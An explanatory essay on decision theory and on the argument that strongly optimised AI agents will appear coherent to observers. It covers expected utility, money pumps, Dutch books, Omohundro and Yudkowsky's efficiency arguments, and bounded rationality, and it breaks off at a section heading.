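# Why sufficiently intelligent agents may look like boundedly rational agents from the outside

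## Describing an agent by its beliefs, its utilities and its limits

What could people predict about the behaviour of an agent more capable than themselves? An agent here is anything that chooses between courses of action, such as a person, a company or a computer program. Predicting every choice of a more capable agent seems hopeless, because someone who could predict every move of a stronger chess player could play those moves and be just as strong.

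Some artificial intelligence researchers think that people could still predict something more general. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), Steve Omohundro argued that self-improvement would push programs with very different designs towards the rational agent of economics textbooks, even though people who understand today's version of a program that rewrites itself might not understand tomorrow's. Around 2015, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, made a more guarded claim in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*. He argued that a strongly optimised agent will look to people as if it holds consistent beliefs and pursues consistent goals, because the agent, or whatever process produced it, could have removed any inconsistency that people could predict.

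Both claims take their vocabulary from decision theory, the branch of economics and philosophy that deals with choice when the outcome is uncertain.

### Probability, utility and the umbrella

Decision theorists describe an agent by two sets of numbers, probabilities and utilities. Probabilities measure how strongly the agent believes something. For example, a walker who gives rain a probability of 0.6 is somewhat more confident of rain than of dry weather. Utilities measure how strongly the agent prefers one outcome to another. These preferences don't have to be about money or pleasure, so an agent that cares only about the welfare of strangers also has utilities.

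An option that yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability is a lottery, whether or not anyone sells tickets for it. Its expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In symbols, if *p*(*o*) is the probability of outcome *o* and *u*(*o*) its utility,

EU = Σ *p*(*o*) · *u*(*o*).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when she puts the probability of rain at 0.6. Her utility is 10 for staying dry without an umbrella, 5 for staying dry with one, and 0 for getting wet. Taking the umbrella guarantees her a utility of 5, while leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

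If her utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the order of the outcomes is the same as before, with free hands best and a soaking worst. But taking the umbrella is now worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it. Her choice depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between the utilities as well as their order. The unit and the zero point are arbitrary, much as they are for temperature, so doubling every utility or adding seven to each would change none of her choices.

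### The four axioms

We can't directly observe that a walker assigns an outcome a utility of 5. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive such numbers from a person's preferences, if those preferences are consistent in certain ways.

Write A ≻ B when the agent prefers A to B, and A ≿ B when it either prefers A or is indifferent between the two. Let *p*A + (1 − *p*)C stand for the lottery that gives A with probability *p* and C otherwise. The four conditions, in roughly the form that Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, gives them, are these:

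- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries. For all A and B, A ≿ B or B ≿ A, or both.
- Transitivity: its comparisons line up in an order. If A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C.
- Continuity: a good enough chance of something better makes up for a small enough risk of something worse, and a bad enough chance does not. If A ≻ B ≻ C, then there are probabilities *p* and *q*, strictly between 0 and 1, such that *p*A + (1 − *p*)C ≻ B ≻ *q*A + (1 − *q*)C.
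- Independence: mixing the same third option into both sides leaves a preference as it was. If A ≻ B, then *p*A + (1 − *p*)C ≻ *p*B + (1 − *p*)C for every C and every *p* strictly between 0 and 1.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences obey all four, there is a utility function *u* such that A ≿ B exactly when the expected utility of A is at least that of B. The function is unique apart from its unit and zero point. Decision theorists call this kind of result a representation theorem.

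The proof sets the utility of the best outcome at 1 and of the worst at 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability of the best outcome at which the agent is indifferent between having the intermediate outcome for certain and gambling on the best against the worst. With her original utilities, the walker would give up a dry but encumbered walk for a gamble between free hands and a soaking if the chance of free hands were above one half. With the altered utilities, the threshold is one third. Leaving the umbrella at home gives her a 0.4 chance of free hands, so she takes the umbrella with the original utilities and leaves it with the altered ones. For more complicated lotteries, independence allows one to replace each prize with the gamble that matches it, which reduces the whole lottery to a single chance of the best outcome. The agent then prefers whichever lottery offers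 the larger chance.

The axioms concern how an agent ranks lotteries. They don't involve money, trades, losses, an opponent or the passage of time. The theorem applies only if the agent's ranking satisfies them, and why an actual agent's ranking should do so is a separate question. The theorem also takes the probabilities as given, like those of a roulette wheel, although the statistician Leonard Savage later found axioms from which the agent's degrees of belief can be derived as well.

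Omohundro told his audience that it is hard to argue that a system with a complicated history must obey somebody's list of axioms. He thought it was much more convincing to argue that a system that breaks the axioms will end up worse off. So he rebuilt the theory around what he called vulnerabilities, which are ways an agent can use up resources with no benefit by its own standards.

### Paying for inconsistency

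His best-known example is a circular trip, which Yudkowsky turned into a series of taxi rides. Suppose that an agent prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and would pay a $50 fare to act on each preference. Starting in Berkeley, the agent pays $50 to go to San Francisco, another $50 to go to San Jose, and another $50 to return to Berkeley. It is now $150 poorer and willing to make the same trip again.

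Each ride makes sense by the agent's own preferences, but together those preferences violate transitivity. An agent that ranks San Jose above San Francisco and San Francisco above Berkeley should not rank Berkeley above San Jose. This criticism holds whatever anyone else thinks of the three cities, because it assumes only that the agent would rather keep $150 than lose it, other things being equal. The round trip is then a dominated strategy, because staying at home saves the agent $150 and is no worse in any other respect it cares about.

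Philosophers call a series of trades like this a money pump. The name dates from 1965 and the idea from at least ten years earlier. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) retells the 1955 version, in which a dean offers a new professor three contracts in a cycle and collects $20 at every exchange.

An agent that keeps paying for taxis around the same loop of cities does not necessarily have inconsistent preferences. *Consistencies as meta preferences* describes a traveller who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and spends weekends in San Jose. This person travels the same loop and pays the same fares, but gets something for the money, because they prefer San Francisco on a working day, which is a different outcome from San Francisco on a Saturday. The loop shows inconsistency only if the agent's preferences between the cities hold regardless of when it is there and what it came to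 do, and an observer who sees only the taxi rides can't tell whether they do.

An agent that knows all three offers in advance can also avoid the loss, by foreseeing it and declining the first ride. Gustafsson accepts this as an objection to the simple money pump, and builds more elaborate ones that also exploit agents who look ahead. He uses these to defend completeness, transitivity and independence, but for continuity he finds only something that is almost a money pump. As Bales explains it, an agent that violates continuity may pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk of some bad outcome, the same penny to avoid a 0.01 per cent risk, and the same penny to avoid any smaller risk. That is peculiar, but the agent gets a slightly safer lottery for its penny, so it has not suffered a certain loss. Even if the rest of the argument works, then, an appeal to losses alone does not establish continuity,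 which the theorem also requires.

Beliefs can also guarantee that an agent loses money. In the standard example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, an agent has a degree of belief of 0.51 that a statement is true and 0.51 that it is false. If the agent bets at prices that match its beliefs, it will pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the statement is true, and 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is false. A bookmaker who sells it both tickets takes in $1.02 and pays out $1 whether the statement is true or false, so the agent is certain to lose two cents. On tickets worth $10,000, it would lose $200. If both degrees of belief were 0.49, the bookmaker would instead buy both tickets from the agent for 98 cents and collect $1.

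Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. *Dutch Book Arguments*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, presents the general theorem that anyone whose betting prices violate the axioms of probability is vulnerable to a Dutch book. A converse theorem from 1955 shows that anyone whose prices obey the axioms is not vulnerable, given suitable restrictions on the bets. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti called degrees of belief "coherent" if they are safe from Dutch books. In the debate about AI, the word also covers preferences: a coherent agent has beliefs that obey the probability axioms and preferences that rank options by the expected value of some utility function.

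An incoherent agent is certain to lose money only if somebody places the bets with it and settles them. It may never meet a clever bookmaker, or may decline to gamble, and a bookmaker who took the wrong side of every bet would guarantee it a gain. A bookmaker may also lack the knowledge to exploit the incoherence. On a common version of the axioms, every logical truth must have probability 1, so a mathematician who gives 0.5 to a conjecture that later turns out to be a theorem of logic was incoherent all along. To exploit her, a bookmaker would have had to know that the conjecture was true, which nobody around her did. Most people would say that 0.5 was a sensible thing to believe.

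### Acting as if

An agent can satisfy the axioms without calculating with probabilities or utilities. Milton Friedman and Savage illustrated this in 1948 with an expert billiard player, who makes his shots as if he knew the equations of motion and could solve them at a glance. A program that looks up every choice in a long table is a more extreme case. If the entries are consistent with one another, the program's preferences obey all four axioms, even though it contains no probabilities or utilities.

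Bales distinguishes two claims about advanced AI. The first is that such a system will have explicit degrees of belief and an explicit utility function, use them to compute expected utilities, and choose the option with the highest. The second is that it will act as if it did this. He defines preferences by how the agent would choose, and thinks that which claim is true doesn't matter for predicting what a system will do.

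A representation theorem could support only the weaker claim. Preferences that fit an expected-utility description also fit others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rational choice points out, including some in which the same agent has degrees of belief that break the probability axioms and fails to maximise expected utility. Choices alone therefore cannot show which description is true. Philosophers have tended to treat beliefs and utilities as psychologically real, while economists have tended to treat them as a compact description of preferences. Okasha (2016), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, holds that the philosophers' reading is better for describing how agents behave, and that the economists' reading is indispensable for saying how they should. His view of description is in slight tension with Bales's indifference to what is inside the agent. Past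 choices are a guide to new ones only as long as whatever produced them keeps working in the same way, and two agents with identical records might choose differently in a situation new to both.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, first claims that any agent must "behave as if" it maximised expected utility or else be open to exploitation. He then claims that a self-improving system will need its utility function written down explicitly, so that its later versions go on serving the same goals. The theorem behind the first claim does not support the second, which rests on further assumptions about how systems modify themselves. Yudkowsky's claim concerns how an agent would look from outside, so a lookup table, a neural network or a calculating machine could each make it true.

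### Simon and the limits of calculation

No physical agent could carry out the textbook calculation in full. The umbrella problem has two possible states of the world, but a problem that depends on 300 separate yes-or-no facts has 2³⁰⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Herbert Simon, an American social scientist and one of the founders of AI, built a different account of choice on this fact in 1955. The rational man of economics knew all his options, could work out what would follow from each, and had a complete ranking of the results. Simon wanted a notion of rationality suited to the information and computing capacity of real organisms. His chooser decides what would be good enough, looks at options one at a time, and takes the first that meets the standard. For example, someone selling a house sets an acceptable price and sells to the first bidder who offers it,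 without estimating every bid that might arrive later. If no acceptable bid comes, the seller gradually lowers the price. Simon soon called this procedure satisficing. The general idea of rational choice by an agent with limited time, memory and computation is now known as bounded rationality. Later researchers turned it into formal theories, only some of which keep expected utility as the ideal.

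A boundedly rational agent will often look foolish in hindsight. Suppose the seller accepts $400,000 on Tuesday, and on Wednesday a stranger turns up who would have paid $450,000. She could have done better, but only someone who knew about the stranger could have told her so. If her neighbours had known on Monday that a richer buyer was coming, and she could have asked them, it would be fairer to call the sale a mistake. Yudkowsky's argument depends on this kind of distinction. In the Arbital article he concedes that perfect coherence takes more computation than any bounded agent has. He expects only the large departures from it to disappear, the ones that people could specifically predict in advance.

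### Five views and three questions

Yudkowsky argues that enough optimisation pressure, whether from design, training, selection or self-modification, will leave an agent that looks coherent to people. Theorists of bounded rationality object that limited computation needs its own model, and that an ideal agent with added noise is the wrong one. Other critics grant that a capable agent will avoid certain losses, but deny that it needs a utility function to do so. Others complain that the description is empty, because any behaviour maximises some utility function if one can choose the function freely. Bales, among others, argues that full consistency is not worth what it takes to achieve, so optimisation will stop well before reaching it.

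Much of the disagreement is about three questions. How much can an observer infer about an agent's beliefs and utilities from its behaviour alone? Do stronger systems choose more consistently than weaker ones? As systems improve, do their remaining mistakes become unpredictable to people?

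## The case that strong optimisation removes every inconsistency people could predict

Yudkowsky's argument grew out of work by Omohundro. Omohundro's *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007) makes the same case as his Singularity Summit talk, that self-improvement leads towards the rational agent of economics. His *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), a paper for the first conference on artificial general intelligence, includes approximately rational behaviour among the "drives" of advanced AI, meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

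### What evolution leaves in place

A male bird once mistook its reflection in the shiny bumper of Omohundro's car for a rival. It flew at the reflection for hours and came back every day for a month, which didn't help it survive or reproduce. Omohundro argued that if the species had evolved among shiny bumpers, males that ignored them would have outbred males that attacked them. But evolution removes mistakes only in situations the species encounters, so other mistakes can persist until something new, such as a car, exposes them.

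Economic competition also does nothing about a weakness until somebody discovers it. Someone who accepts losing bets then gives other people a reason to offer them, and the losses give the victim a reason to change. Omohundro expected a self-improving program to go further, because it could search its own design for weaknesses that nobody had exploited yet. It would have an incentive to remove every one of them, "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources".

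That condition matters because no physical agent has enough resources to remove every inconsistency. In his version of the argument, Yudkowsky in effect proposes which ones an agent could remove with limited resources.

### Turning an inconsistency into a loss

The argument needs a link between inconsistency and loss, since nothing would remove an inconsistency that never cost anybody anything. The circular taxi ride supplies one link, for preferences that violate transitivity. For independence, Yudkowsky uses a simplified version of a puzzle that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. It involves two separate choices:

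| Choice | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million for certain | 90% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |
| 2 | 10% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 9% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

Most people offered the first choice take 1A, and most people offered the second take 2B. Either answer is reasonable by itself. Someone might take 1A because a first million would change their life and four more would add little. But no utility function over amounts of money is consistent with both answers.

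To see why, set the utility of receiving nothing at 0, which is harmless because the zero point is arbitrary. Preferring 1A to 1B then requires

*u*($1m) > 0.9 · *u*($5m).

Preferring 2B to 2A requires

0.09 · *u*($5m) > 0.1 · *u*($1m),

and multiplying both sides by ten gives

0.9 · *u*($5m) > *u*($1m),

which is the reverse of what the first preference required. The conflict arises because option 2A is the same thing as a one-in-ten chance of getting 1A, and option 2B is the same thing as a one-in-ten chance of getting 1B. Independence says that putting both options behind the same one-in-ten chance should not change which of them the agent prefers.

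Some people concluded from Allais's puzzle that the axioms were wrong, since so many sensible people break them. In the Arbital article, Yudkowsky replies by constructing a trade in which someone with these preferences pays money and gets nothing in return. Two ten-sided dice, one for the tens and one for the units, will produce a number from 00 to 99. A switch determines which gamble the agent holds. Setting A gives it 2A, which pays $1 million on any number from 90 to 99, and setting B gives it 2B, which pays $5 million on any number from 91 to 99.

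The switch starts at A. The agent prefers 2B, so it pays a penny to move the switch to B. Then somebody rolls the tens die. If it shows 0 to 8, the agent wins nothing at either setting. If it shows 9, setting A now guarantees $1 million (option 1A), and setting B gives a 90 per cent chance of $5 million (option 1B). The agent prefers 1A, so it pays another penny to move the switch back.

| Tens die | Agent leaves the switch alone | Agent accepts both offers |
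|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | Nothing | Nothing, and 1 cent poorer |
| 9 | $1 million | $1 million, and 2 cents poorer |

Whatever the dice show, the agent would have done better to leave the switch alone, so accepting the offers is a dominated strategy. The loss is small only because the example uses pennies. An agent willing to pay $1,000 for each move of the switch would lose $1,000 or $2,000.

As with the taxi loop, an agent that foresaw the second offer could refuse the first. The trade also assumes that the agent cares only about the money it ends up with. Someone might feel much worse about winning nothing after turning down a certain million than after losing a long shot. These would be different outcomes for them, so they could choose 1A and 2B consistently.

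Yudkowsky treats the taxi ride and the switch as instances of a general rule that any agent whose behaviour fits no consistent probabilities and utilities will do something similarly self-defeating. He holds that a large family of theorems shows this. The two examples don't establish anything so general, and *There are no coherence theorems* disputes that any theorem does. He also makes a weaker argument, that no rival to probability theory and expected utility has comparable support from so many differently phrased conditions. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), his longer treatment of the same step, begins by asking why expected utility should be the best way to make decisions, since its popularity in textbooks is no reason for an AI to care about it.

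### Who removes the losses

Intelligence alone does not make an agent consistent. Psychologists can easily get people to express circular preferences in the laboratory, especially if they hide the relevant questions among others. Yudkowsky attributes this to the human mind's many drives, which grow stronger or weaker as circumstances change. So he needs a reason to think that highly optimised agents will be more consistent.

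His reason is that several kinds of optimisation pressure work against the same losses. An agent with shifting desires may notice that it has spent $150 on taxis and is back where it started, and change its own habits. If it does not notice, its programmers may, and they would rather their program didn't waste money. Training that rewards results will tend to reinforce behaviour that avoids the waste, and selection will tend to favour agents that avoid it. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* describes similar routes, but claims only that they push agents towards coherence, not that agents will get there.

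None of this requires anyone to have heard of the axioms. The programmers only have to see that money spent on taxis achieved nothing, whether or not they think circular preferences are irrational. Yudkowsky expects an advanced agent to discover the general pattern eventually, as people have, but the argument would work even if the agent only fixed losses one at a time.

These pressures may not remove every inconsistency. Omohundro's point about evolution applies equally to training, which can correct a program only in situations that arise during training or closely resemble them. A program may also lose something that the people training it do not measure. For example, suppose a program that designs documents prefers typeface B to A, C to B, and A to C. If its developers score it only on readability, and switching typefaces carries no penalty, nothing in training discourages it from cycling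 through them. Wasted money is a convenient example of a loss because nearly everyone minds it.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that a very advanced agent could end up with a particular form of incoherence if the optimisation pressure that produced it was sure not to remove that form. He adds that the agent would also have to tolerate the flaw, because otherwise it would modify itself to remove it.

People often tolerate such flaws. *AI prediction case study 5*, which assesses Omohundro's forecast, notes that humans seldom try to become more rational and that some deliberately avoid it. One example is the Puritan minister John Cotton, who warned that learning and wit made a person fitter to serve Satan. A commenter replied that attitudes like Cotton's probably come from quirks in how human minds evolved. Even if that is right, the example shows that an agent can know about an inconsistency and be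 able to work on it, yet have another goal that gives it a reason not to. Whether an agent corrects itself therefore depends on its goals as well as its intelligence.

### Why no agent can be perfectly coherent

Even an agent that wanted consistency above all else would fail to achieve it. Yudkowsky's example uses the rule that the probability of two statements both being true cannot exceed the probability of either statement alone (P(A and B) ≤ P(A)).

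Suppose A is an unproved theorem and B is a lemma, an intermediate result that would help to prove A. Someone asks the agent how likely A is, and after some thought it answers 0.3. They then ask how likely it is that A and B are both true. The agent had not thought of B before, but it now sees that B is plausible and that A would follow from it quite easily, so it answers 0.5. It has given A and B together a higher probability than it gave A alone, and the only evidence it received between the two answers was the second question.

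This differs from the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a combination of two things to be more likely than one of them alone. The agent in the example never holds such inconsistent beliefs at the same moment, because it raises its probability for A to at least 0.5 as soon as it thinks of the lemma. But an onlooker who wrote down both answers could still point to a violation of the rule.

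To avoid every violation of this kind, the agent would have to think of every helpful lemma before answering any question about any theorem. No agent with finite computing power can do that, so the claim that advanced agents will be perfectly coherent is false. Yudkowsky offers two weaker claims instead.

One claim is that some theory of rationality for bounded agents exists, and that advanced agents will appear to people to obey it strictly. The theory would have to deal with logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about questions that enough reasoning could settle, such as whether a theorem is true. Yudkowsky finds this claim quite plausible, but acknowledges a large gap in it, because he cannot say what the theory is. Nobody has written the theory down, so it is hard to test whether an agent obeys it.

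The other claim is that people will not be able to predict any specific large violation of coherence. If a violation is simple enough for people to predict, the agent can predict it too and correct it beforehand. A violation large enough for people to care about will also do enough damage to be worth correcting. Yudkowsky thinks that any practical conclusions should rest on this claim about prediction and not on the unknown theory.

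The word "specifically" limits Yudkowsky's claim to mistakes that people can identify in advance. An onlooker could safely bet that, over a thousand pairs of questions about theorems and lemmas, the agent will break the rule at least once. That prediction does not refute him, because it doesn't identify a mistake the agent could fix. He would be wrong if the onlooker could name the theorem and the lemma and say beforehand that the second answer would be higher than the first. That would require thinking of a lemma the agent had missed, which people could do with an agent worse than they are at mathematics but would find much harder with a better one.

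### Mistakes that an observer could predict

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* turns this idea into a definition. An agent is efficient relative to an observer, in a given domain, if it never makes a real error there that the observer could systematically predict. So the same chess program can be efficient relative to a beginner but not relative to a grandmaster.

The agent is epistemically efficient if the observer cannot predict whether its estimates will be too high or too low. For example, a vastly intelligent machine would not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but people should not expect to predict that its estimate will be 10 per cent too high. Any reasoning that led them to this prediction would also be available to the machine, which could lower its estimate accordingly.

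An agent is instrumentally efficient if its plan does at least as well, by its own preferences, as the best plan an observer can think of. Arbital's example is an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose someone predicts that it will follow a certain plan, and an observer thinks of another that would produce more paperclips. The observer should conclude that the machine will not follow the predicted plan, unless that plan is better than it looks or the observer's own plan has a hidden flaw. The machine may not follow the observer's plan either, because it may have found a better one.

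An agent can be coherent without being efficient. It could have perfectly consistent beliefs and preferences but know almost nothing, and a well-informed observer could then predict many of its errors. An efficient agent, however, will not follow a dominated strategy that the observer can foresee. If the observer knew that the agent was about to pay for a taxi ride that ended where it began, the observer could think of a better plan, such as staying at home, so the agent would not be efficient.

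### Why the expected error is zero

For estimates, a short calculation makes the idea exact. Let *X* be the unknown quantity, *K* everything the agent knows and *O* everything the observer knows. Write E[*X* | *K*] for the expected value of *X* given *K*, which is the average of its possible values weighted by their probabilities given *K*. Assume that the agent knows everything the observer knows, that both start from the same probabilities, and that the agent's estimate is exactly E[*X* | *K*]. Then the observer's expectation of the agent's estimate is

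E[ E[*X* | *K*] | *O* ] = E[*X* | *O*].

The right-hand side is the observer's expectation of *X*, so the observer expects the agent's estimate to equal the true value on average. Statisticians call the equation the law of iterated expectations. It means that if I average over all the estimates a better-informed person might reach, I get my current estimate.

For example, suppose a warehouse contains either 100 or 200 crates, and the agent and the observer consider these equally likely. The agent reads a stock report that both know to be right 80 per cent of the time. If the report gives 200, the agent's estimate is 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 100 = 180. If the report gives 100, its estimate is 120. The agent's estimate is therefore always wrong, by 20 crates when the report is right and by 80 when the report is wrong.

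The observer still can't predict whether the agent's estimate will be too high or too low on average. Before anyone reads the report, the observer expects 150 crates and expects the agent's estimate to average 150. Seeing the report doesn't help. If it gives 200, the observer sees an 80 per cent chance that the agent's estimate is 20 too low and a 20 per cent chance that it is 80 too high, so the expected error is zero. An efficient agent can therefore make large errors, and an observer can even know roughly how large they will be.

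Each assumption is necessary, as changing the example shows. If the observer has secretly counted the crates and found 100, the agent no longer knows everything the observer knows. The observer then expects the agent to overestimate by 20 crates with probability 0.8 and by 80 with probability 0.2, or by 32 on average.

If the observer instead believes the reports are right 95 per cent of the time, the observer and the agent no longer share the same probabilities. When the report gives 200, the observer expects 195 crates and thinks the agent's estimate of 180 is 15 too low. Whether the agent is really mistaken depends on how reliable the reports are. People who disagree with a more capable agent will often think it is biased, but sometimes their own estimates will be the biased ones.

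Finally, the agent might read the report, know how reliable it is, and repeat the figure of 200 without doing the calculation. The observer would then expect the agent's estimate to be 20 crates too high. This case matters most for Yudkowsky's argument, because an agent with limited computation can have all the relevant information and still not work out what follows from it. The calculation assumes that the agent handles its information coherently, so it gives no reason to think that optimisation will produce such an agent.

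That reason has to come from the claim that the agent can correct with little effort whatever people can predict with little effort. A commenter on Arbital put this as an informal proof. It assumes that an AI will correct any bias it knows about, and that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, is by definition better than people at predicting its own remaining errors. If people could predict one of those errors, the superintelligence could too, and would already have corrected it. The proof is valid, but its second assumption contains most of the conclusion. An AI could be better than people at nearly everything and still be worse at noticing a particular flaw in itself.

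Searching for flaws also takes more work than fixing a known one. An observer has to find only one predictable mistake, while the agent has to find every mistake that any observer might find, before the observer does. According to Arbital, the agent must always be able to learn a model of the world that predicts at least as well as any that people or their institutions use, and must be able to consider every useful strategy that people could think of. If people sometimes found a true hypothesis that the agent couldn't consider, they could predict some of its errors.

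With those abilities, the result for estimates has a counterpart for plans. Let *u* be the agent's utility function. If the agent considers every plan *s* that the observer can think of, and chooses the plan with the highest expected utility given what it knows, then

E[*u*(chosen plan) | *K*] ≥ E[*u*(*s*) | *K*] for every such *s*.

Taking the observer's expectation of both sides gives

E[*u*(chosen plan) | *O*] ≥ E[*u*(*s*) | *O*].

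So the observer should not expect any plan they come up with to serve the agent's goals better than the plan the agent chose. They may still dislike what the agent does, since the formula is about the agent's utilities, not theirs.

### Share prices, chess engines and companies

The nearest everyday parallel to epistemic efficiency is the price of a heavily traded share. Hardly anyone can reliably predict which large company's shares will move by 10 per cent in the next month, even though prices sometimes collapse and so were in some sense wrong beforehand. Economists who believe in efficient markets will conclude that a theory of the economy is wrong if it implies that someone can make such predictions reliably. Arbital recommends at least as much scepticism towards anyone who proposes to improve on an efficient agent's estimates.

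Chess is a better example of instrumental efficiency than markets, which do not choose plans. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* compares a chess program from 1985 with one from 2015. A decent amateur might beat the older program and notice that it moves its queen too often. An ordinary player can find no such habit in the newer program, and can explain its moves only by saying that they probably help it win. If a move looks bad to them, they should conclude that they have missed something.

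The same page suggests imagining an efficient paperclip maker as a time machine that looks ahead to the result of every possible action and always takes the one that leads to the most paperclips. The comparison is meant to stop people from treating the agent as a person they could persuade, for instance, that trading with humans would get it more paperclips. But the comparison exaggerates what the agent can do. A time machine could produce the key to any code at once by looking ahead to see which key works, while a real agent would have to compute the key.

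According to Arbital, chess programs at the time were not efficient relative to the best human players, and no known agent was instrumentally efficient relative to all people outside very limited domains such as noughts and crosses. Even systems that beat every human can make mistakes that people learn to exploit, as some game-playing programs have.

Companies are a more awkward comparison, because they face strong competition and still make mistakes that outsiders can see. Arbital notes that a share price often jumps when the company dismisses its chief executive, or abandons a policy that many investors had known for years was a mistake. Such mistakes last because the investors who see them cannot make money by correcting them. By contrast, anyone who spots a mispriced share can profit by trading it, which moves the price towards the right level.

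A loss can be visible to many people and still persist for years if none of them has both the power and the incentive to stop it. An agent that can rewrite itself is in a better position, since it both suffers the loss and can fix the cause. But this advantage may disappear if the agent consists of many parts with different aims. Omohundro observed that a collective agent is often irrational as a whole because its parts each act rationally but conflict with one another. A large AI system made up of many cooperating programs might be irrational in the same way as a company.

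### Where the argument could fail

Yudkowsky lists several ways his argument could fail. One is that some inconsistencies might do the agent no harm, so correcting them would not be worth even a tiny amount of computation. People could predict these inconsistencies but could not use them to make the agent waste resources or to bring about a result it liked less. The typeface program is an example as long as changing typefaces is free. If somebody charges the program a penny for each change, its inconsistency loses it money, so there is again pressure to correct it.

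The argument may also not apply to some unusual designs. Yudkowsky thinks the range of possible minds is so large that it very likely includes at least some highly optimised systems that would look systematically incoherent to people. His argument is about what to expect by default, when one knows nothing specific about the agent's design.

Another possibility is that probability theory and expected utility are not the best way to think. Humans have not been around long enough to be sure that nothing better exists, and an agent using something better might look incoherent by the standards of the older theory. Yudkowsky argues that people could predict a specific inconsistency on these grounds only if they knew the better theory and following it led to something like the circular taxi ride. He adds that advanced agents will in any case use, at best, some bounded approximation of textbook probability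 theory.

Yudkowsky also identified an unstated step at the end of the argument. Even if an agent has no damaging inconsistency that people could predict, it does not strictly follow that people should reason about it as if it were coherent. The agent might have many inconsistencies that are individually unpredictable, and treating it as coherent might then give worse forecasts than treating it as erratic. He knew of no relevant case in which the step fails, but accepted that such a case would be another loophole.

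The remaining loophole is that an agent could be powerful without being highly optimised. Yudkowsky treats these properties separately because only optimisation removes inconsistencies. Arbital's *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized* sets out the separate premise that any agent powerful enough to affect humanity's survival will have been under strong and general optimisation pressure. One reason to believe this is that the practical ways of building such an agent tend to involve a lot of optimisation. Another is that an agent that became powerful without it would probably optimise itself.

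An exception would have to escape both. The page's example is a system that becomes powerful because its makers run known algorithms on an enormous amount of computing power. They would then somehow have to prevent it from modifying itself or creating other agents, which looks like the harder part.

Readers who later discussed the page online reported that Yudkowsky gave this premise a probability of 75 per cent. Neither the version Yudkowsky and alexei last edited in December 2015 nor the one Yudkowsky and Bagiński edited in November 2025 contains the figure, so the readers' report is the only evidence for it. If they were right, Yudkowsky thought there was about a one in four chance that a powerful agent would fall outside the argument. The figure applied to the premise, not to the claim that highly optimised agents look coherent.

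The 75 per cent is also hard to interpret, because the premise sets no threshold for strong optimisation. Known algorithms can themselves be highly optimised. Dijkstra's algorithm, for example, finds the shortest route through a network very efficiently. Large language models are also hard to classify. Their developers put huge amounts of computing power into known training methods, which resembles the page's example of a weakly optimised system, but training is itself a strong optimisation pressure.

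### How much depends on it

Yudkowsky concludes that if the claim is probably true, people who make predictions about advanced AI in general should not describe it as making specific, visible mistakes of consistency. A forecast that a highly capable AI will keep paying for circular taxi rides needs some special reason. But unless the claim is almost certain, he writes, coherence "should not be a load bearing premise" of a plan for building AI safely. Such a plan needs further safeguards in case the agent is not coherent or some better theory exists.

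The same uncertainty means people might be able to build an incoherent agent on purpose, if that helped make it safe. They would have to resist both the pressures that produced the agent and any pressure it applied to itself or to agents it created. Yudkowsky thinks this might be possible, though difficult.

A commenter on Arbital's efficiency page argued that efficiency in every domain would be enough to cause many of the effects people worry about from AI, but that almost none of those effects require it. People usually discuss systems that are smarter than humans in some ways, and neither the economic value of such systems nor the difficulty of making them safe changes abruptly once they become smarter in every way. The commenter also thought that assuming an agent is smarter in every way makes the safety problem easier, and was willing to start from an agent that is efficient only relative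 to an average college graduate.

The reply conceded that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion needs. It defended the idea as a quick answer to the common mistake of predicting that a very capable AI will pursue a goal in one way when a person can already see a better way. This answer requires the AI to be efficient only in the domain under discussion and relative to the person who sees the better way.

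## The case that limited computation calls for a different model of rationality

Yudkowsky could not say what theory of rationality a bounded agent would follow, but computer scientists, psychologists and physicists have proposed several. In their view, a capable agent looks from the outside like something that uses its computation well, and its choices can differ systematically from those of an expected-utility maximiser. If so, it is wrong to model such an agent as an ideal agent with some random error added.

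### Can anything maximise expected utility?

Bales reports an argument that van Rooij and colleagues and Bossaerts and colleagues both made in 2018. A problem is intractable if the time it takes to solve grows so fast with its size that no realistic computer could handle every large case. Maximising expected utility is intractable for an agent that distinguishes enough states of the world. Merely acting as if it maximised expected utility is intractable too, because an agent that always chose what the calculation would recommend would have solved the same problem by other means. A lookup table doesn't help, because it would need an entry for every state, and something would have to compute every entry.

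Bales thinks this shows less than it seems to. An agent that sorts the weather into just wet and dry can easily maximise expected utility, although it will treat drizzle and a thunderstorm alike. An agent with a more detailed picture of the world could approximate the expected utility calculation, or do it correctly only in the situations it meets most often. Expected utility maximisation would then be a good but imperfect model of its behaviour.

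The accuracy of the expected-utility model depends on the kind of errors an agent makes when it approximates the best choice. If the errors are small and fall equally in every direction, an observer loses little by ignoring them. But if the agent uses a shortcut that errs the same way every time, an observer who knows the shortcut can make correct predictions where the expected-utility model would be wrong.

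### The best program for a given machine

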